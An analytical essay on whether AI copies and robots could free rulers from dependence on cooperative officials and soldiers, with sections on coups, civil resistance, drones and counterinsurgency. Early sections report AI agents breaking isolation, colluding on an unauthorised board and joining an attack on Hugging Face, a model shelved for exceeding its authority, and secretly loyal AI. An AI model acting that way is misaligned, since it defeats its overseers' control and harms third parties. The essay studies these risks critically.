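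The uniformity of AI copies can also hurt a ruler. If each worker has a one-in-ten chance of refusing an order, twenty independent officials will almost never all refuse at once, but twenty identical copies will do so one time in ten. When copies that run the tax office, the payroll and the police records all refuse, the ruler loses all three together. A hidden flaw or a successful attack could have the same effect, whereas bribing one human official doesn't corrupt the others.

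He could protect himself by using several unrelated systems, but that would bring back some of the independent refusals. If four different systems each fill five of the 20 posts, the chance that all 20 comply falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A ruler therefore has to choose between protection against breakdown and protection against refusal. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent providers. The arithmetic supports this if the systems are different, but four products built on one underlying model would count as one system.

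### Loyalty to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, think developers and governments would face pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions, especially in official use. They warn that decisions that each look defensible might still overcome that pressure and produce an AI workforce loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Managers have argued that stricter ethical rules would slow the work, so the system follows any legal instruction, including those that help someone to seize power later.

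Forethought also considers the risk that an AI system could appear to serve the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. It thinks the heads of AI companies are most likely to create such systems, particularly if they have already replaced their own staff with obedient AI. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and spread from a few systems to a whole workforce. Researchers have built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but there is no public evidence that anyone has put a secretly loyal system into a government.

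AI workers with a hidden loyalty would be as dangerous to a ruler as to his subjects. A president who replaced his civil service with AI might find that it was loyal to the head of the company that built it rather than to him.

### Whether a ruler could rely on the copies

A ruler cannot easily verify whom an AI system serves. Most rulers could not build one, so they would depend on the engineers who trained it and the specialists who inspected it. Like a competent vizier, these people could betray the ruler and would be well placed to judge when betrayal would benefit them. The ruler might approve their work without understanding it, as a commissar might countersign battle orders.

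But he would find it easier to investigate 50 engineers than to vet 100,000 officials, and he could ask rival teams to test the same system. Even so, an AI system might behave well in a test and differently afterwards, just as the four hidden opponents in the finance ministry passed their interviews.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence on the more basic question of whether AI agents stay within their instructions even when nobody has tried to corrupt them. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

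*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government that had bought the agents rather than developed them would probably have needed more than a week to find out.

OpenAI later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell from the release alone how far the company has solved the problem.

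These episodes are evidence against the idea that a ruler could already fill his offices with dependable staff. They are much weaker evidence that the public is protected. Brecht refused to work for Kapp, whereas the agents went beyond what their orders allowed, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. An AI tax collector with the same fault might seize too much money to meet a target, which would leave the ruler with a badly run tax office and the taxpayers no safer. Robodebt suggests that a government can tolerate that kind of failure for years when the harm falls on other people.

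The evidence also comes from cybersecurity tests and a company's internal trials, so it may not carry over to ordinary office work. And a ruler would compare AI with the staff he could otherwise get. Trotsky kept employing tsarist officers even after some had defected with whole units, because the alternative was worse.

A ruler could use other AI systems to supervise unreliable agents, which would make commissars very cheap. But a supervisor copied from the same model may share its faults. The July agents also cooperated even though OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, so a ruler could not assume that AI supervisors would stay independent of the agents they supervised.

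### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

Developers could use copyability against a would-be dictator. If they train a system to refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse, including copies in posts where a frightened human official would have given in. Forethought recommends that developers write this rule into their contracts with governments and into the documents that define how their models should behave. It also wants AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 showed that a developer may insist on limits and that a government can turn to another supplier.

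Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI. Law works partly through punishment, and he argues that an AI system is neither motivated by sanctions nor susceptible to them. An official may refuse an illegal order because he fears prison after the next election. An AI system has no such fear, so whether it follows the law depends entirely on its training. It could still be trained to refuse illegal orders, and courts can still punish the people who build it and give it orders. But Veitch is right that the threat of a later trial, which restrains some officials even under a bad government, would not restrain the system itself.

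A ruler who controlled the system could also retrain it. This would be easiest with an open-weight model, because he could alter a copy without asking the developer. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, he would need the company's help, and its staff might refuse or tell the public. Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader could not remove alone.

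Even a system that always obeyed the law would serve a dictator who came to power lawfully, as most German officials served Hitler. A ruler with a majority in parliament can change the law, and one who has filled the courts with allies can change how judges interpret it. Every copy of the system would follow the new law at once, whereas human officials would adapt at different speeds and some would resign.

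Developers could reduce this danger by training systems to refuse certain acts, such as falsifying election results, whatever the law says. But that would give a private company a say in how a country may govern itself, and even a government that did not intend to abuse its power would have reason to object. No rule settles this conflict completely, because an AI that always obeys the state offers no protection when the state acts wrongly, and one that obeys its developer's principles leaves the public dependent on whoever writes them.

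### Switching the copies off

Human civil servants can keep working slowly and by hand after a power cut, but AI copies stop when their computers do. A government that had given 100,000 posts to copies in a few data centres would depend on the people who supplied the electricity, maintained the machines and held the passwords, and on foreign chip makers for any new machines.

Forethought assumed that AI would be as efficient as the human brain when it gave its figure of up to 10 billion copies by 2030. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computation, the same hardware would run at most 10 million copies. That would still be enough to staff most governments, but not to replace most workers at the same time. A ruler would have to choose whether to use the copies in his ministries, his army or the companies that paid his taxes.

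A ruler could reduce the danger of a shutdown by building backup sites, installing generators, and dividing the passwords among people who distrust one another. But until robots can do their jobs, he would still need technicians and armed guards at every site, and the guards would have to obey him when somebody came to switch off the machines.

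## Soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and robots as their replacement

Guards outside a data centre could obey or refuse orders, like soldiers and police anywhere. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd may have his own view of whether it is right, but he also has to think about what other units will do, because it is dangerous to be in the minority. He may go to prison if he refuses and the others obey, or soon face a court run by the people he fired at if he fires and the others refuse.

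### Refusal as a coordination problem

Naunihal Singh studied military coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argued that officers mostly join whichever side they expect other officers to join. Earlier writers had compared a coup to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or to an election, which the more popular side wins. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the people Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

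Soldiers facing a crowd are in a slightly different position from those choosing between a government and a junta, but research summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* suggests that they too consider who is likely to win.

Suppose a ruler has 100 units. Thirty obey any order, and the other 70 obey only if they expect at least 50 of the 100 to obey. All 100 obey if everyone expects full obedience, but only 30 obey if the 70 expect one another to refuse. Both outcomes are stable because every unit's expectation proves correct and no unit would gain by acting differently on its own. The units may dislike the ruler equally in both cases.

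This would explain why a government can look secure for years and then lose its army in a few days. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had taken many precautions against coups, which often include splitting the forces into rival organisations. These governments could seem extremely stable until a nonviolent uprising brought them down.

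Now suppose the ruler replaces 20 of the 70 wavering units with machines that always obey. At least 50 units will then obey whatever happens, so the 50 remaining waverers always expect enough obedience, and they obey too. He has made mass refusal impossible by automating a fifth of his force. With 19 machines, it could still happen. The number he needs is

m = k − a

where k is the number of obedient units that the waverers need to expect and a is the number that would obey anyway. If the waverers needed to expect 80 obedient units instead of 50, he would need 50 machines.

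It also matters which units he replaces. Replacing loyal units with machines would achieve nothing, since those units were going to obey. A ruler who could not tell loyal units from the others and replaced units at random would need about 29 machines instead of 20.

Rulers have always been able to try the same thing with people by recruiting a larger palace guard, but they had to find enough loyal recruits. Machines solve that problem only if the people who run them cannot refuse either. A ruler gains nothing from machine units whose crews waver like everyone else. If the machines are copies of one system, a single fault could also stop all 20 at once.

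Singh's critics think he leaves out too much of what soldiers believe. Orbach points out that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that his data begin too late to include the Kapp Putsch. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and no officer who thought him divine could still support it. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that one of Singh's own cases, a Ghanaian coup attempt in 1967, failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Beliefs like these would change how many of the 100 units in the example obey unconditionally, and how much support the others need to see. If soldiers regard a ruler as legitimate, the ruler may not need machines to replace them.

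### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials had President Mikhail Gorbachev confined to his holiday home in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics much more independence. The group included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the interior minister, Boris Pugo, who between them commanded almost every armed man in the country. The next morning, the group announced that Gorbachev was ill and that a state committee had taken over, and about 4,000 soldiers and more than 300 tanks moved into Moscow.

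The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. He drove to the Russian parliament building, the White House, and around midday he climbed onto a tank outside it and called for a general strike. The evening television news, which the plotters supposedly controlled, broadcast some footage of this. Viewers of the plotters' press conference could see the hands of the acting president, Gennady Yanayev, shaking.

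Tens of thousands of people came to the White House, built barricades, brought the tank crews food and argued with them. That evening Major Sergei Evdokimov agreed to turn his few tanks round to defend the building. They were too few to hold off the army, but other units could see that part of it had changed sides. Yeltsin's supporters exaggerated such defections. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the supporters persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were leaving them in great numbers.

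The plotters planned to storm the White House early on 21 August, with the KGB's Alpha unit leading and paratroopers and interior ministry troops supporting it. Officers who scouted the building reported that an attack would kill a great many people. Alpha's officers later said they had decided not to take part. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers and had been in contact with Yeltsin's side, delayed. During the night three young men died when protesters tried to block a column of armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass. The plotters, by now almost certain that their troops would not obey, cancelled the assault. Later that morning Yazov ordered the army out of Moscow, and by the next day Gorbachev was back.

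The officers described their refusal after the coup had failed, when it was something to be proud of. Some had probably been waiting to see who would win, as many German officials did in 1920. Grachev hedged and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup, so The Strategy Bridge overstates the top officers' unity when it says they all supported it. It treats Moscow as an especially hard test for Singh's theory because the coup failed despite this supposed unity. The plotters did begin with far more force than Yeltsin had, but they lost it within three days as soldiers changed their minds about what other soldiers would do.

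They also needed only a small part of that force. A few hundred men willing to storm one building on one night might have been enough to capture Yeltsin, though perhaps not to hold together a country that was already breaking up. In a crisis, a small robot assault force could therefore be much more useful to a ruler than its share of his army suggests.

Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial sent him to prison for five years. In June his army entered the city without him and fired on the crowds.

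### How often security forces refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure how much refusal matters. They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only if the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale.

Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defection by security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success. Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make defection more likely, but they found no significant effect when they tested this directly.

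The fourfold difference may overstate how much defection improves a campaign's chances, because soldiers who wait to see which side is winning will defect to campaigns that were going to succeed anyway. The data record each campaign only in its peak year, so they cannot be used to separate defections that helped a campaign succeed from those that happened because it was already winning.

Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections by security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials may have changed sides instead, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Obedient robots would not have stopped those officials from changing sides. But some governments may have given way because they doubted that their troops would shoot, and they would have had less reason for doubt if they had robots.

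*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) suggests that the effect of nonviolence was missing because earlier studies had grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. When the researchers separated them, they found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. People can easily shirk by arriving late, aiming over protesters' heads or pretending not to see someone climb a fence, but a machine that worked as its owner intended would not.

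The best-known claim from this research is that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, 53 per cent of the time against 26 per cent in a 2008 article. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which shares the article's title, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, made the claim famous. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main regressions and found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. Many such campaigns are probably missing from the data, because a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never be recorded. Dworschak cites the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 missing campaigns in South America alone. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

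Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that Chenoweth and Stephan's book had misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument. They concluded that the data gave no clear support for a substantial advantage to nonviolence, but also no sign that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title describes the evidence for nonviolent resistance as "surprisingly strong".

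That argument is about nonviolence, but the missing failures also affect the figures on defection. The police presumably obeyed in most of those failures, so including them would add cases with neither defection nor success and strengthen the statistical link between the two. It would also show that security forces obey more often than the existing data suggest.

### Noah Smith's forecast after twelve years

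Smith forecast in a Quartz article, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, that autonomous drones would replace the infantryman. He dates the article to 2013, but the version on his blog, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, is from March 2014. The later year fits the Quartz text better because it mentions Tom Perkins, an investor who became notorious in January 2014 for comparing criticism of the rich to Nazi persecution.

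He expected drones to be able to fight people on their own "sometime in the next couple of decades", or by about 2034. He argued that even Stalin and Mao had needed to win people over. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, he thought, their rich owners, the "Robot Lords", would not need to, and their rule could last forever.

In 2025, in *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith declared that the war in Ukraine had "utterly vindicated" him. He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reported that drones caused most of the daily casualties and that very little infantry was left at the front. Drones and artillery covered a zone 20 to 25 kilometres deep. The war has so far proved Smith right against critics who told him at the time of his forecast that jamming would defeat drones and that drones would lack firepower.

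But he had predicted autonomous drones, and in the same article he writes that people still pilot them. The supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. Kofman adds that artillery remains important, especially in fog, wind and rain. Both countries have also kept recruiting soldiers in very large numbers. The political part of the forecast has not come true, since no government has yet used robots to free itself from the need for loyal soldiers and police.

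Smith's prediction about autonomy still has about eight years to run, and he set no date for the Robot Lords, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure. It is also too early to count Ukraine as evidence for the political half of the forecast. By 2025, Smith's emphasis had shifted to how countries would have to reorganise their industry and supply chains to produce enough drones.

### How many people a robot still needs

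A Ukrainian crew operating small attack drones usually has two to four people, including a pilot and someone to prepare the explosives. Other people repair and modify the drones in workshops, and drivers deliver them. Kofman observed in 2025 that casualties in Ukraine's army had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops, so the drones had moved many people back from the front, but the army still needed them.

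Kofman said that most Ukrainian units also had a platoon, company or battalion of ground robots by then, and that these take more skill and training to use. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025. They mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but a few have fought. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present. People steered the robots remotely in both attacks.

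Autonomy has advanced in small steps. On some drones, software can follow a target over the last few hundred metres after a pilot has chosen it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using software to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three at a time, so that an attack took three people instead of nine. The Ukrainian and Russian armies change their equipment every few months, so the number of people per machine may well have fallen further by late 2026.

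Partly autonomous robots could let a ruler rely on fewer people long before anyone built a fully autonomous soldier. Suppose he wants 1,000 robots on patrol in his capital day and night. If each needs its own pilot and pilots work 40 hours a week, he needs 4,200 pilots. If one person can supervise 20 robots, he needs 210. If he also needs one mechanic for every ten robots in both cases, the total falls from 4,300 people to 310.

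Finding 310 loyal people is much easier, and this changes the example of the 100 units. Suppose the soldiers of one loyal unit could run machines as strong as three units. The ruler could retrain ten of his 30 loyal units to run such machines and disband 20 of the waverers. He would then have 20 ordinary loyal units, machines as strong as 30 units, and 50 waverers. Mass refusal would be impossible, just as it was with 20 machines that needed no crew.

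Distance may also help him. In Moscow, people could climb onto a tank and argue with its crew, but a crowd can't talk to a pilot in a guarded building across the city. But those 310 people could still stop all 1,000 robots by walking out together.

Police robots are much less advanced. In July 2016 Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, and reversed the decision a week later after protests. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, with an officer beside it, and withdrew it within months. Drones are more useful because they can reach an emergency quickly and follow a suspect, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

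Humanoid robots might one day do that. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, mostly by Chinese companies, and many of these went to laboratories, exhibitions and factory trials. China's armed forces alone have about two million people. The bigger problem is that to arrest someone who resists, a robot has to climb stairs, open doors and hold a struggling person without injuring him badly. Killing him is technically far easier, and armed drones can already do it.

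### Governing people or guarding mines

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay written during the wars in Ukraine and Iran, prompted a long dispute over what a ruler could do with machines that are better at killing people than at arresting them. The essay suggests that democracy spread partly because gunpowder made armies depend on large numbers of men. It warns that robots may follow orders that soldiers would refuse, and that governments may be able to identify and kill dissenters cheaply. Governments could then easily ignore mass protests, although a single hacker or saboteur might still do serious damage.

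Some readers doubted the history. One objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by 1500 without bringing democracy. Another argued that freedom depends less on how many soldiers an army needs than on whether its best soldiers come from a large, skilled class that can organise. On that view, it matters whether the decisive fighter of the future is a young engineer with a drone or an executive with an advanced AI model. Ukraine's drone crews look more like the engineer, and they could keep some political influence as long as armies need many of them.

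The main objection, made by one critic, is that occupying a country is now harder than defeating its army, because guerrillas can make occupation ruinously expensive. A modern economy also produces little for a government if people refuse to work with it. Robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to cooperate, and being able to identify opponents does not make it profitable to kill them.

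A defender of the essay replies that this objection assumes the ruler wants a working society. If robots do the work, he may want only the mines and factories that supply materials for more robots. He can fence these off and ignore what people outside think of him.

The critic answers that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population. Guarding a mine's five-kilometre perimeter with robots 50 metres apart takes 100 robots, but guarding just one side of a 1,000-kilometre railway that carries its ore to port would take 20,000 at the same spacing. People who live along the railway can therefore demand something in return for leaving it alone, and the critic expects a sensible ruler to make a deal with them that looks like trade.

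But the critic makes one exception, for a ruler willing to kill or drive out the whole local population. Another reader said the disagreement depends on this willingness. Both sides accept that robots could guard a mine in an empty district. They also seem to agree that a ruler who will not empty the district must reach an agreement with the people in it.

Several readers objected that recent wars do not require occupation, because a state that wants only to destroy an enemy's missiles and factories can bomb them and leave. This is true of foreign wars, but a ruler has to keep governing his own country. Protesters can force him to choose between concessions, violence and losing control of the streets. The critic guesses that governments that choose violence lose between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, but he gives no source.

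Until now, a ruler who wanted to kill or expel large numbers of people has needed many others to do it for him. In February 1944 Stalin used about 120,000 security troops and officers to deport nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush, roughly one for every four people deported. Robots could let a ruler do the same with far fewer willing helpers.

But human helpers have often been willing. In July 1942, before a German reserve police battalion massacred the Jews of Józefów in Poland, its commander told the men that those who did not feel up to it could step out. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once, although others avoided the shooting later. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when the people in front of them could be their own neighbours, as in Moscow. Rulers have long known this, and the essay mentions that they used to recruit police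 from a different ethnic group. Robots would therefore increase the danger most for people who now rely on soldiers seeing them as their own, and least for minorities whom the army already despises.

A ruler prepared to clear a district would still have to consider who worked there. If the miners, the train crews and the mechanics who repaired his robots all lived in it, clearing it would also shut down the mine.

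## Cheap countermeasures by weaker parties

In the mine example, guarding one side of the railway took 20,000 robots, but people who wanted to stop the trains would need to find only one gap. Weaker parties have often held off stronger ones this way, by finding something cheap that an expensive system handles badly. A countermeasure is any tactic or device that cancels an opponent's technical advantage. Forecasters who judge a new weapon by its early results tend to leave out countermeasures because nobody has invented them yet.

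The contest usually runs in a cycle. A government fields a costly system, and its opponents lose people and equipment until they notice what the system misses. They then change how they move or fight, which makes the system less effective. The government pays for an improvement, and its opponents look for a new weakness. Each round uses up resources on both sides, so the cycle lasts only as long as both can sustain it.

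### The cost condition

Let S be the amount the stronger side can spend, W the amount the weaker side can spend, and k the cost that the weaker side imposes for every dollar it spends. The weaker side can keep going as long as

k > S / W

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion and its opponents $5 million, so S/W is 400. The opponents build decoys for $500 each, and each decoy draws a missile that costs $100,000. Then k is 200, which is too low to exhaust the government's budget. The opponents' $5 million buys 10,000 decoys, which use up $1 billion worth of missiles and leave the government with half its money. If each missile cost $300,000, k would be 600 and the government would run out first. But if it then developed a $5,000 interceptor, k would fall to 10, and intercepting all 10,000 decoys would cost only $50 million.

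S and W are the amounts each side is willing to spend, which may be much less than it owns. A ruler fighting to stay in office may spend nearly everything he has, because he cannot withdraw as a foreign power can. The condition is therefore harder to meet against a ruler in his own country than against an equally rich foreign power.

### The sensor barrier on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the 1960s North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Trucks, bicycles and porters carried the supplies in small loads that were hard to find, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops to block the route. Jason, a group of scientists who advised the government, proposed using machines instead. Their plan included a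 barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors along the Trail, which they thought might take about a year to install, according to the magazine's *Igloo White*.

The system, code-named Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. According to *Igloo White*, a page by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, aircraft dropped sensors along the Trail, other aircraft circled overhead to relay the signals, and a centre in Thailand interpreted them and passed targets to commanders, who sent planes to attack. John Correll, in the magazine's article, puts the number of sensors at 20,000. An Air Force analyst quoted by the Vietnam War Commemoration (2019) boasted that "we wired the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine". The same source gives the size of the zone for detecting vehicles as 100 by 40 kilometres.

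The system impressed General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam and was by then the Army's chief of staff. In October 1969 he forecast that the automated battlefield was no more than ten years away. Sensors would follow the enemy, computers would assess the reports, and heavy weapons would strike almost at once, so armies would need fewer foot soldiers. The Texas Observer (1969), quoting the New York Times, reported his vision of battlefields where "we can destroy anything we locate". He still expected the Army to need mobile forces to surround and block an enemy and drive him to where the weapons could hit him, according to extracts published as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*.

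#### What the barrier achieved

Wikipedia's *Operation Igloo White* puts the cost of the system at roughly $1 billion to $1.7 billion to design and build, and about $1 billion a year to run. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the 1970–71 dry season, which would put the running cost at less than $50,000 a truck. But American intelligence agencies discounted pilots' reports by 75 per cent, according to an Air Force Magazine article quoted in flyingpenguin's *USAF Operation Igloo White*. That would raise the figure to about $200,000 a truck. The article calls the discount arbitrary, however, and says that pilots tended to claim too many trucks and the agencies to accept too few.

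The North Vietnamese also used decoys. The historian Paul N. Edwards wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that they played recordings of truck engines and hung up bags of urine to confuse the sensors, so that American aircraft bombed empty jungle. Decoys were probably not the main reason the barrier disappointed. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy. He attributes this to the jungle cover, the North Vietnamese's resilience and control over when to fight, the limits of the technology, and how little the Americans knew about the Trail.

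Cost did not force the Americans to stop, since $1 billion was little more than 1 per cent of their defence budget. They were leaving the war for other reasons, and North Vietnam only had to keep the Trail open until they left. On 30 March 1972 the North invaded the South with heavy artillery. South Vietnamese troops, with American air support, eventually stopped the invasion.

The sensors did no better against the invaders' guns. Between June and September 1972, the Air Force planted more than 700 sensors, at an estimated cost of $5.2 million, to locate artillery by its sound. Its engineers had warned that the noise of battle might drown out the signals. When the first pattern of sensors failed, the Air Force planted them closer together and then tried another pattern. The project led to 204 air strikes and claims of seven guns destroyed or damaged, but Nalty reports that nobody could prove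 the sensor data had led to the destruction of any of them.

The barrier could not replace troops, partly because a sensor can detect only that something made a noise or shook the ground, while a soldier can search a cave or question a driver. Troops also force an enemy to react, as Westmoreland had recognised when he spoke of surrounding and blocking him. Because there were too few troops in Laos, the truck drivers could hide under the trees and choose when to move.

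The machines also depended on skilled people. American commanders thought Igloo White too complex and expensive to hand over to South Vietnam, so they offered a simpler version. Its first flight was a month late because the aircraft's wiring diagrams were out of date, and the equipment worked only after an American sergeant, Clarence Long, traced the faults without the diagrams.

In 1979, at the end of Westmoreland's ten-year forecast, the US Army still had more than 700,000 soldiers. He was largely right that armies would learn to destroy what they could locate, but his forecast failed mainly because opponents got good at hiding.

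### Why mechanised armies struggled against guerrillas

The same difficulty arose outside Laos. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Before the First World War, governments defeated the rebels in about 80 per cent of cases. Afterwards, the great powers won 40 per cent of their wars and other states won 33 per cent.

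Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this decline to mechanisation. They divided the number of soldiers in each army by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles it had in the year before the war, then sorted 167 wars since 1918 into four levels. Armies at the lowest level had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and those at the highest had between 11 and 108. After they allowed for differences such as terrain, type of government and foreign support for the rebels, an army's expected chance of victory was about 50 per cent lower at the highest level than at the lowest.

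The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 89 per cent. For wars since 1945, the interval extends to a fall of 116 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its estimated size. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. But governments may send helicopters mainly to wars they are already finding difficult.

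Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that mechanised armies learn too little about the people around them. Until the First World War, armies bought or seized much of their food locally, and so learned who lived where and who was quarrelling with whom. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and has fewer soldiers to patrol villages, so it struggles to tell guerrillas from bystanders. When it punishes both, the bystanders have a reason to join the guerrillas.

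#### Two American divisions in Iraq

To test this explanation, Lyall and Wilson compared two neighbouring American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers per vehicle and the 101st Air Assault Division about 68. The 101st made 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and the tips it received from residents rose from none a week in May 2003 to about 370 a week in January 2004. The 4th patrolled mostly in vehicles. It arrested 33 people a day, three times as many as the 101st, and the Army's inspector general found that it was detaining whole villages because its soldiers could not tell who was worth detaining.

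The 101st faced about five attacks a day, while the 4th had the highest known rate of attacks of any American division in Iraq. In Sharqat, a town divided between the two, the mayor asked for the 101st to take over all of it. But the 101st lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34. Walking among residents gave soldiers information but exposed them to attack, a risk governments buy machines to avoid.

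The comparison covers only two divisions, and the 4th faced a harder political situation because its area included Saddam Hussein's home region. One of the researchers had also served as a divisional planner in Iraq. The researchers call the comparison suggestive, not definitive.

In a later study, *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in 1989–2016. This counts against the claim that mechanised armies cannot tell guerrillas from civilians, since such armies would probably kill more civilians, but he did not test who won. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* that how commanders use a force matters as well as how many vehicles it has. The 4th might have learned more if its commanders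 had ordered more men out of their vehicles.

For a ruler at home, the findings about foreign occupation and foreign help may matter more than the one about vehicles. Lyall and Wilson estimate that being a foreign occupier cut a government's chance of victory by 59 per cent, and that rebels with both outside aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country cut it by 87 per cent. A ruler's own police speak the language, and his opponents may have no refuge. He could still lose contact with the public if he replaced the police with robots, though cameras and informants would make up for some of this.

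### Drones, jamming and interceptors

Small attack drones have gone through several rounds of the cycle in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each.

Most early drones depended on a radio link to the pilot, so both armies tried to jam it. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, with Russian jamming a major cause. One answer was software that follows a target after the link fails. Another, which spread from 2024, was a drone that receives the pilot's commands through a thin optical fibre it unwinds behind it. Jamming has no effect on this drone, but the fibre adds weight and cost and can snag or break. Both armies responded with a simple defence, hanging nets over important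 roads.

Larger drones show how quickly the cost condition can reverse. Estimates for the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities range from about $20,000 to $50,000 each, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. If a drone costs $35,000 and the defender fires one Patriot at it, the defender spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. Ukraine could not have afforded this for long, so it used guns and cheaper missiles where it could and developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each interceptor costs $3,000 and it takes two to stop an attacking drone, k falls to 0.17. The attacker then loses more money than the defender on every drone that is stopped, though one that reaches a power station can do millions of dollars' worth of damage.

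Ukraine has kept fighting a richer Russia, which suggests that cheap weapons can help a weaker party, but Ukraine is also a state with factories, foreign money and an army. A protest movement cannot order 4.5 million drones, and the government it opposes can ban the sale of parts and buy the same weapons for the police. Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people holds only if ordinary people can get enough of them.

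### What opponents attack when machines replace soldiers

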